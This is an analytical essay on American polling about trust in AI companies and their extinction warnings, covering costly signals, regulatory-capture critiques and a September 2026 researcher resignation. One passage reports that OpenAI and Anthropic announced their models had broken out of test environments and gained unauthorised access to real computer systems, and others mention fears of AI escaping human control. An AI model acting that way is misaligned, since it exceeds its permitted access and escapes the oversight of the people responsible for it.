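Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 about AI scientists rather than executives. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* gives these average scores out of five, with higher scores being more favourable.

| Measure | AI scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists in general |
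| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56–3.60 |
| Shared values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19–3.22 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.26–2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85–2.93 |

AI scientists came last on all three. Their trustworthiness score of 2.97 is close to the middle of the scale, which might mean that people had no opinion, but their scores for unintended consequences are too low for that explanation. Those low scores also weaken Amodei's argument. If people distrusted AI only because they distrust large institutions, they would have no obvious reason to rate AI scientists so far below other scientists.

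Baker's explanation does not fit the Annenberg results very well either. People's opinions of AI scientists hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, and the news they followed was a much weaker predictor of those opinions than of opinions of climate scientists. If warnings in the news were causing distrust, heavy news readers should differ more from everyone else, unless the warnings had already reached nearly everybody.

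The timing of opinion changes in other polls is no clearer. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which trust in businesses' use of AI fell in 2026 after rising for two years. Executives were giving extinction warnings throughout those two years, so the warnings did not prevent the rise. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to more than half in 2026, according to the Pew Research Center. Most of that increase came between December 2022 and August 2023. The extinction statement appeared in that period, but millions of people also first tried ChatGPT then, and no poll can separate the effects of the two.

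The most common fears in Anthropic's survey were losing jobs (64 per cent), becoming too dependent on AI (56 per cent) and misinformation (52 per cent). People worried about criminal use and surveillance much more often than about AI acting on its own. This suggests that extinction warnings were not the main source of public unease. AI executives may still have contributed to it, because Amodei has also warned repeatedly about jobs. In TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, Benedict Collins recalls Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, and argues that AI has earned its bad reputation through uses such as surveillance.

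### What a warning costs

If people suspect AI companies of trickery, a warning will earn trust only when they think the company means it. Economists and biologists use the term "costly signal" for an action that can prove sincerity because someone who was pretending would lose too much by taking it. A guarantee on a used car is an example, because a dealer who knows the car is about to break down will not want to pay for the repairs.

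A warning is stronger evidence that a company is sincere when issuing it hurts the company's business, but only if that harm deters cynical companies more than sincere ones. For example, a listener might at first think a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If warnings do no harm and bring publicity, perhaps 90 per cent of sincere companies and 60 per cent of cynical ones will issue one. Hearing a warning should raise the listener's confidence in the company's sincerity only to 60 per cent. If warnings hurt business, perhaps 60 per cent of sincere companies and 5 per cent of cynical ones will issue one, and the listener's confidence should rise to 92 per cent.

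Anthropic's warnings have hurt the company. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, pointed out that the June order gave investors a new worry just as Anthropic prepared to go public, since the government had shown it could switch off the company's main product. But Anthropic did not expect the order, which it called a misunderstanding, so the harm is weak evidence of its motives before June, and its decision to keep issuing warnings afterwards is stronger evidence.

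Anthropic has also benefited from its warnings. Gioino reports that the company's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate customers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. Keeping Mythos from the public meant giving up sales, but it also advertised to every large company that Anthropic had something extraordinary, so a cynical company might well have done the same.

The clearest costly signal came in early 2026, when Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration told government agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. That week Claude overtook ChatGPT in American phone app downloads for the first time, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

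The increase in downloads is some of the best evidence that the public rewards a company for giving something up. But the app was free to download, the dispute publicized it, and some of the new users may simply have disliked the administration. The increase also shows greater acceptance of a product, which is not quite the same as trust in its maker. In the CNBC survey six months later, most young people still distrusted Amodei.

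### Hype, distraction and capture

Critics have offered three main reasons why a company might exaggerate the danger of its own product. The simplest is advertising, since saying that a model could destroy the world implies that it is powerful enough for a customer's ordinary work, such as accounting. A security expert interviewed for the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) called Anthropic's talk of doom a hype machine designed to help it corner the market.

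Another possible motive for these warnings is to distract the public from present harms such as bias and plagiarism. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments offer little evidence that the warnings distract readers, and Anthropic's survey offers little more, since people still listed jobs and misinformation among their fears.

The most common accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Rules that require inspectors and lawyers favour large companies because small competitors can't afford them. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to bring about such rules, and Fortune reports that he later complained that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for long queues.

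Amodei answers that Anthropic has supported rules that burden it more than its smaller rivals, such as a California safety law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but a weaker one when the competitors are nearly as large. It is also weaker for developers who let anyone download their models, since Amodei wants the government to test those models too as they approach the most advanced ones.

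In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander rejects all three charges. He points out that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10 per cent or higher. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the following year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

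Alexander also shows that the executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligent machines in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he discussed on a podcast how to stop companies racing one another. Alexander's last argument is that the warnings would be remarkably stupid as corporate plots. The events of June and the reaction of politicians support this argument. Weeks before Anthropic's share sale, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*).

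Alexander's evidence makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell software, but commercial interests could still affect when and how Anthropic expresses them. A company can sincerely believe something and also notice that saying it in a certain way attracts customers.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. In this myth, AI is dangerous because its makers are geniuses, and journalists assume that the people who build it must know best. Ball thinks the industry now seems to believe the myth itself. His criticism does not depend on anyone lying, so the dates of Amodei's early statements do not answer it, because Amodei could already have believed this flattering myth when he made them.

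The survey of academics is a better but incomplete answer. Most of those researchers had no company to promote, but they work in the same field and may share its assumptions about its importance. Ball's argument is also about who gets to frame the debate. He could be right about that and still be wrong about the danger, since an industry can be proud of inventions that are unsafe.

### Warning and building

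Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, made a more practical criticism in July 2026. In an interview with *The Economist* quoted by 瓦砾村夫, he praised Amodei's principles but said Amodei had created his own problem over Mythos. Musk said people will naturally be alarmed if a company frightens them about a product and then announces that it will release it.

When an AI company warns about its own product, a listener may conclude that the company does not believe the warning, or that it believes it and is reckless. The company may also think that others will build the technology anyway and that a careful company should be among the leaders, which is roughly Anthropic's position. This last explanation is coherent, but it requires the public to trust the company's judgement about its rivals as well as itself, and only 15 per cent of Americans would let AI companies make such decisions.

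The position would be easier to believe if Anthropic said in advance what would make it stop. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on a forum for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, includes the complaint that the company promised to "sound the alarm" if the evidence turned bad but never explained clearly how it would decide to halt. According to The Next Web's timeline, Anthropic weakened its safety pledge in the same six months that it called for an industry-wide slowdown. In 1976, America's swine flu planners also left open the question of what would make them stop.

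A company that stopped on its own would lose a great deal and might achieve little if its competitors carried on, which is why Amodei asks for rules that bind everyone. Stopping is also the action most likely to convince doubters, but Anthropic has good commercial reasons to avoid it, so its critics and its defenders can explain its behaviour equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), who shares the company's fears, credits it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* with bold stands taken at substantial cost, but calls some of its other actions deeply disappointing. Some of Anthropic's staff had similar doubts, and in September 2026 one of them resigned and voiced those doubts publicly.

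## The September 2026 warnings and the polls that followed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. His announcement set off a week of extinction warnings from inside the AI industry, which President Donald Trump dismissed almost at once. Pollsters began questioning Americans within days, so the month can serve as a before-and-after test of the warnings' effects.

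The episode is a weak test of whether such warnings build or erode trust. Pollsters had asked hardly any of the same questions shortly beforehand. The news reached the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group, and people heard the warnings and the president's dismissal within the same few days. Americans also had other reasons to worry about AI that summer, including security failures at the leading companies and the prospect of losing their jobs.

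### From a resignation to the White House

On X, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt", according to Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, which is evidence against a financial motive.

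Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The industry's 2023 statement gave no number or date. Geoffrey Hinton also told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

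On 10 September Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction but was worried about losing the AI race to China.

Two days later Dario Amodei published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow improvements in AI capabilities. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and said Anthropic would take that step whatever its competitors did. Elon Musk and Sam Altman said the same day that they agreed with his concerns. On 13 September, President Trump said the warnings were exaggerated and complained of "negative forces", without explaining who they were (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

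David Sacks, the president's adviser, told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He doubted their motives were purely altruistic, because a company could face enormous liability claims if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack.

### Why this warning spread

The start of this sequence closely fits the social amplification of risk framework, whose 1988 examples of events that can alarm people without hurting anyone include a resignation on grounds of conscience. Coxon's colleagues then acted as what the framework calls amplification stations. Hubinger added a probability to Coxon's message, and another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called it "broadly accurate". Trump tried to play the message down, but he also gave the fear more publicity by repeating it to dismiss it.

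People had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but far fewer people had noticed. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the view counts of three such posts on X.

| Researcher | Left | Date | Views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
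| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 100 million within days |

These are counts of views, so one person may account for several, and a view does not mean that anyone agreed.

Lichtenberg suggests that a backlash against data centres had made the public more receptive to the warnings. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026. By the time Coxon posted, a Reuters/Ipsos survey had found that 64 per cent of respondents did not think it "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77 per cent were worried about higher electricity bills.

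However, opponents' stated objections are practical. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March, 72 per cent of those who opposed a local data centre cited electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise, although interviewers had offered only those three reasons.

That summer's security incidents are a more direct explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anyone who remembered those announcements had a reason to take a warning about uncontrollable AI more seriously than they would have in 2024.

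Chance may also have contributed. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and keep hearing it because others find it plausible. A post that happens to attract attention early can start a cascade when an almost identical one does not. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

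Politicians from both American parties responded to the warnings within days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty. But Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States.

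Coxon's post cannot fully explain this, because Sanders had already been calling for AI safeguards. Safety concerns also affected business. Altman said they would delay OpenAI's initial public offering until at least 2027.

### What pollsters asked

POLITICO and the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20 per cent "significant" and 26 per cent moderate, a total of 63 per cent.

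"Moderate" has no fixed meaning here. One person might use it for a 1 per cent chance of extinction and another for 30 per cent. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) also described a judgement about risk as fear, though people can think a risk is moderate without fearing it.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But they were optimistic about AI's contribution to science and wanted to slow its development, not stop it. After the same week of warnings, YouGov reported growing concern in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

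On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording makes concern easy to express because it refers only to a possibility. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Coxon and Hubinger had mainly warned about AI escaping human control.

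These results show that many Americans were worried about extinction in September 2026, but they do not show how much of that worry was new. In March, 80 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had said they were concerned about AI, but that question, "How concerned are you about AI", covered jobs, fake videos and everything else. A person who worried about losing a job but not about extinction would have counted as concerned in March and not in September, without changing their mind. The seven-point difference between March's 80 per cent and September's 73 per cent is therefore not evidence that the warnings reduced concern.

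Campaigners could just as easily produce the opposite trend. A survey of 1,110 American adults in late 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, found that 36 per cent were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. Comparing that with September's 73 per cent would suggest that fear had doubled. Some of the difference may be real, but the September poll asked about a threat to survival, which is broader than the end of the human race, and the two survey organisations may have reached different kinds of people.

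### The same question, six months apart

Quinnipiac did repeat one question in identical words, asking whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Opinion of AI had become much worse by March but hardly changed between March and September, despite the most widely viewed extinction warning yet. The March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as large, the margin of error for the change between them is nearly 5 points. The true change in the share expecting more harm could therefore be anywhere from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so a large rise is unlikely.

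The question comes closer to measuring acceptance of AI than perceived risk, so the September warnings may have raised concern about extinction without changing the answers. But if the warnings had turned people against AI in general, some sign of that should have appeared in the answers.

Fear for jobs is a plausible cause of the earlier change. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent. The share of employed Americans who worried that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent. Both increases came before Coxon's post and would have continued to influence opinion in September.

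YouGov asks a better question about extinction, namely how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023), compared with 43 per cent of 1,989 adults that November. The heads of the leading AI companies signed their extinction statement between the two polls, so if it raised concern, the effect had probably worn off within six months.

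### Democrats, Republicans and the president

Trump's dismissal could have made extinction risk a partisan question, with his supporters adopting his view and his opponents rejecting it. The best test would have been to ask supporters of both parties the same question on 9 September and again a week later, but the available polls used different questions before and after he spoke. In the table, the March figures come from Quinnipiac, the 13–15 September figures from POLITICO, and the 24–28 September figures from the AP-NORC Center. POLITICO grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote, not by party.

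| Question | Date in 2026 | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | March | 89% | 78% |
| Very concerned about AI | March | 49% | 28% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 13–15 September | 70% | 60% |
| Development should pause | 13–15 September | 58% | 44% |
| AI is developing too fast | 24–28 September | 76% | 54% |

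The parties already differed in March, especially in how strongly people felt. The gaps were about as large in September, but the questions had changed, so comparing the polls cannot show whether the president widened them. The clearest finding is that 60 per cent of Trump's own voters saw at least a moderate risk within days of his saying he had no concerns. Some may not have heard him, but he had not persuaded most of his voters that the danger was imaginary.

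The division seems to have started well before September. Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a gap of 1 point in 2024. Between those years the Trump administration took office, and it strongly favoured fast AI development.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* suggests that the gap between liberals and conservatives opened because liberals became more worried. The share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. It is unclear whether people answered the 2026 survey before or after Trump spoke, so the results cannot be used to measure his effect. The mix of people who call themselves liberal may also have changed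 since 2023.

Americans are much less divided over what the government should do. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes an Annenberg survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Two-thirds thought the government had done too little to control AI, with hardly any difference between the parties. That agreement seems to have lasted through the president's remarks. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that in late September similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

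Neither party had clearly won the public's confidence on AI. Among registered voters, 42 per cent thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29 per cent chose Republicans, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, the Democratic lead was only 23 to 21 per cent, and 39 per cent said neither party could do a good job. Much of the difference between the polls probably comes from the answers they offered, since Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which 13 per cent did.

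Trump's rating was less ambiguous. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 31 per cent approved of how he was dealing with AI and 67 per cent disapproved. Many of those who disapproved may object to his record on regulation or jobs, so the rating does not measure how people viewed his remarks about extinction.

### Sincere but not trusted

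POLITICO's poll offers some of the best evidence for the view that open warnings earn credibility. About half of Americans that week thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity believed it, while only 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

The leaders were thought sincere but were not widely trusted. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 3 per cent of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 per cent had some, 29 per cent did not have much, and 45 per cent had none.

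In the polls, 50 per cent of Americans thought the leaders were sincere, 24 per cent had at least some trust in them, and 2 per cent gave no answer about trust. If the polls questioned similar populations, a minimum of about 24 per cent of Americans thought the leaders were sincere but had little or no trust in them. That minimum assumes that everyone who had some trust or gave no answer also thought the leaders were sincere, so the real share could be much higher.

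That position is consistent. For example, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan might make him seem more honest and his employer less competent. Quinnipiac's question about trust combined these two judgements, so it cannot show whether the warnings improved one and damaged the other.

The September Quinnipiac poll also cannot show whether trust in company leaders rose or fell that month, because Quinnipiac had not asked about them in March. The March poll asked about trust in information generated by AI, and 76 per cent said they could trust it only some of the time or hardly ever. That is close to September's 74 per cent, but trusting a chatbot's accuracy is different from trusting an executive's character. Young Americans had already expressed wide distrust of AI executives in August, so the September warnings did not create that distrust.

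On 13 November YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy they considered the leaders of major AI companies (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). Quinnipiac asked how much people trusted the leaders, not how trustworthy they judged them to be, so the two results cannot form a trend. Either question would be more useful if the pollster repeated it immediately before and after another prominent warning.

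### Regulation and everyday use

Public demand for regulation was high after the warnings, but it began before them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. In March, 74 per cent had already said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. The September questions were new, so there is no earlier result to show whether the warnings increased this demand.

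Support for stopping AI development depended heavily on the alternatives the polls offered. POLITICO found that 48 per cent thought AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. Some people who choose a pause over full speed apparently want something in between, which is roughly what Amodei had asked for.

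Support in a poll does not always become political pressure. In late September, 71 per cent of registered voters told Quinnipiac they preferred candidates who supported stricter rules for AI, but people can prefer such a candidate and still vote on the cost of living. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing an earlier poll for The Argument, worried that only a crisis would make AI matter more to the public. That summer's security incidents may have been a small crisis of that kind, which is another reason to be careful about crediting Coxon with the public's response.

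The September polls offer little evidence about whether anyone used AI less. AP-NORC found that 21 per cent had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or issue on the ballot in the coming election, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with. Changes over the previous year show that growing worry need not reduce use. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points, but the share who had used it to research a topic also rose, from 37 to 51 per cent, and the share who said they had never used it fell from 33 to 27 per cent.
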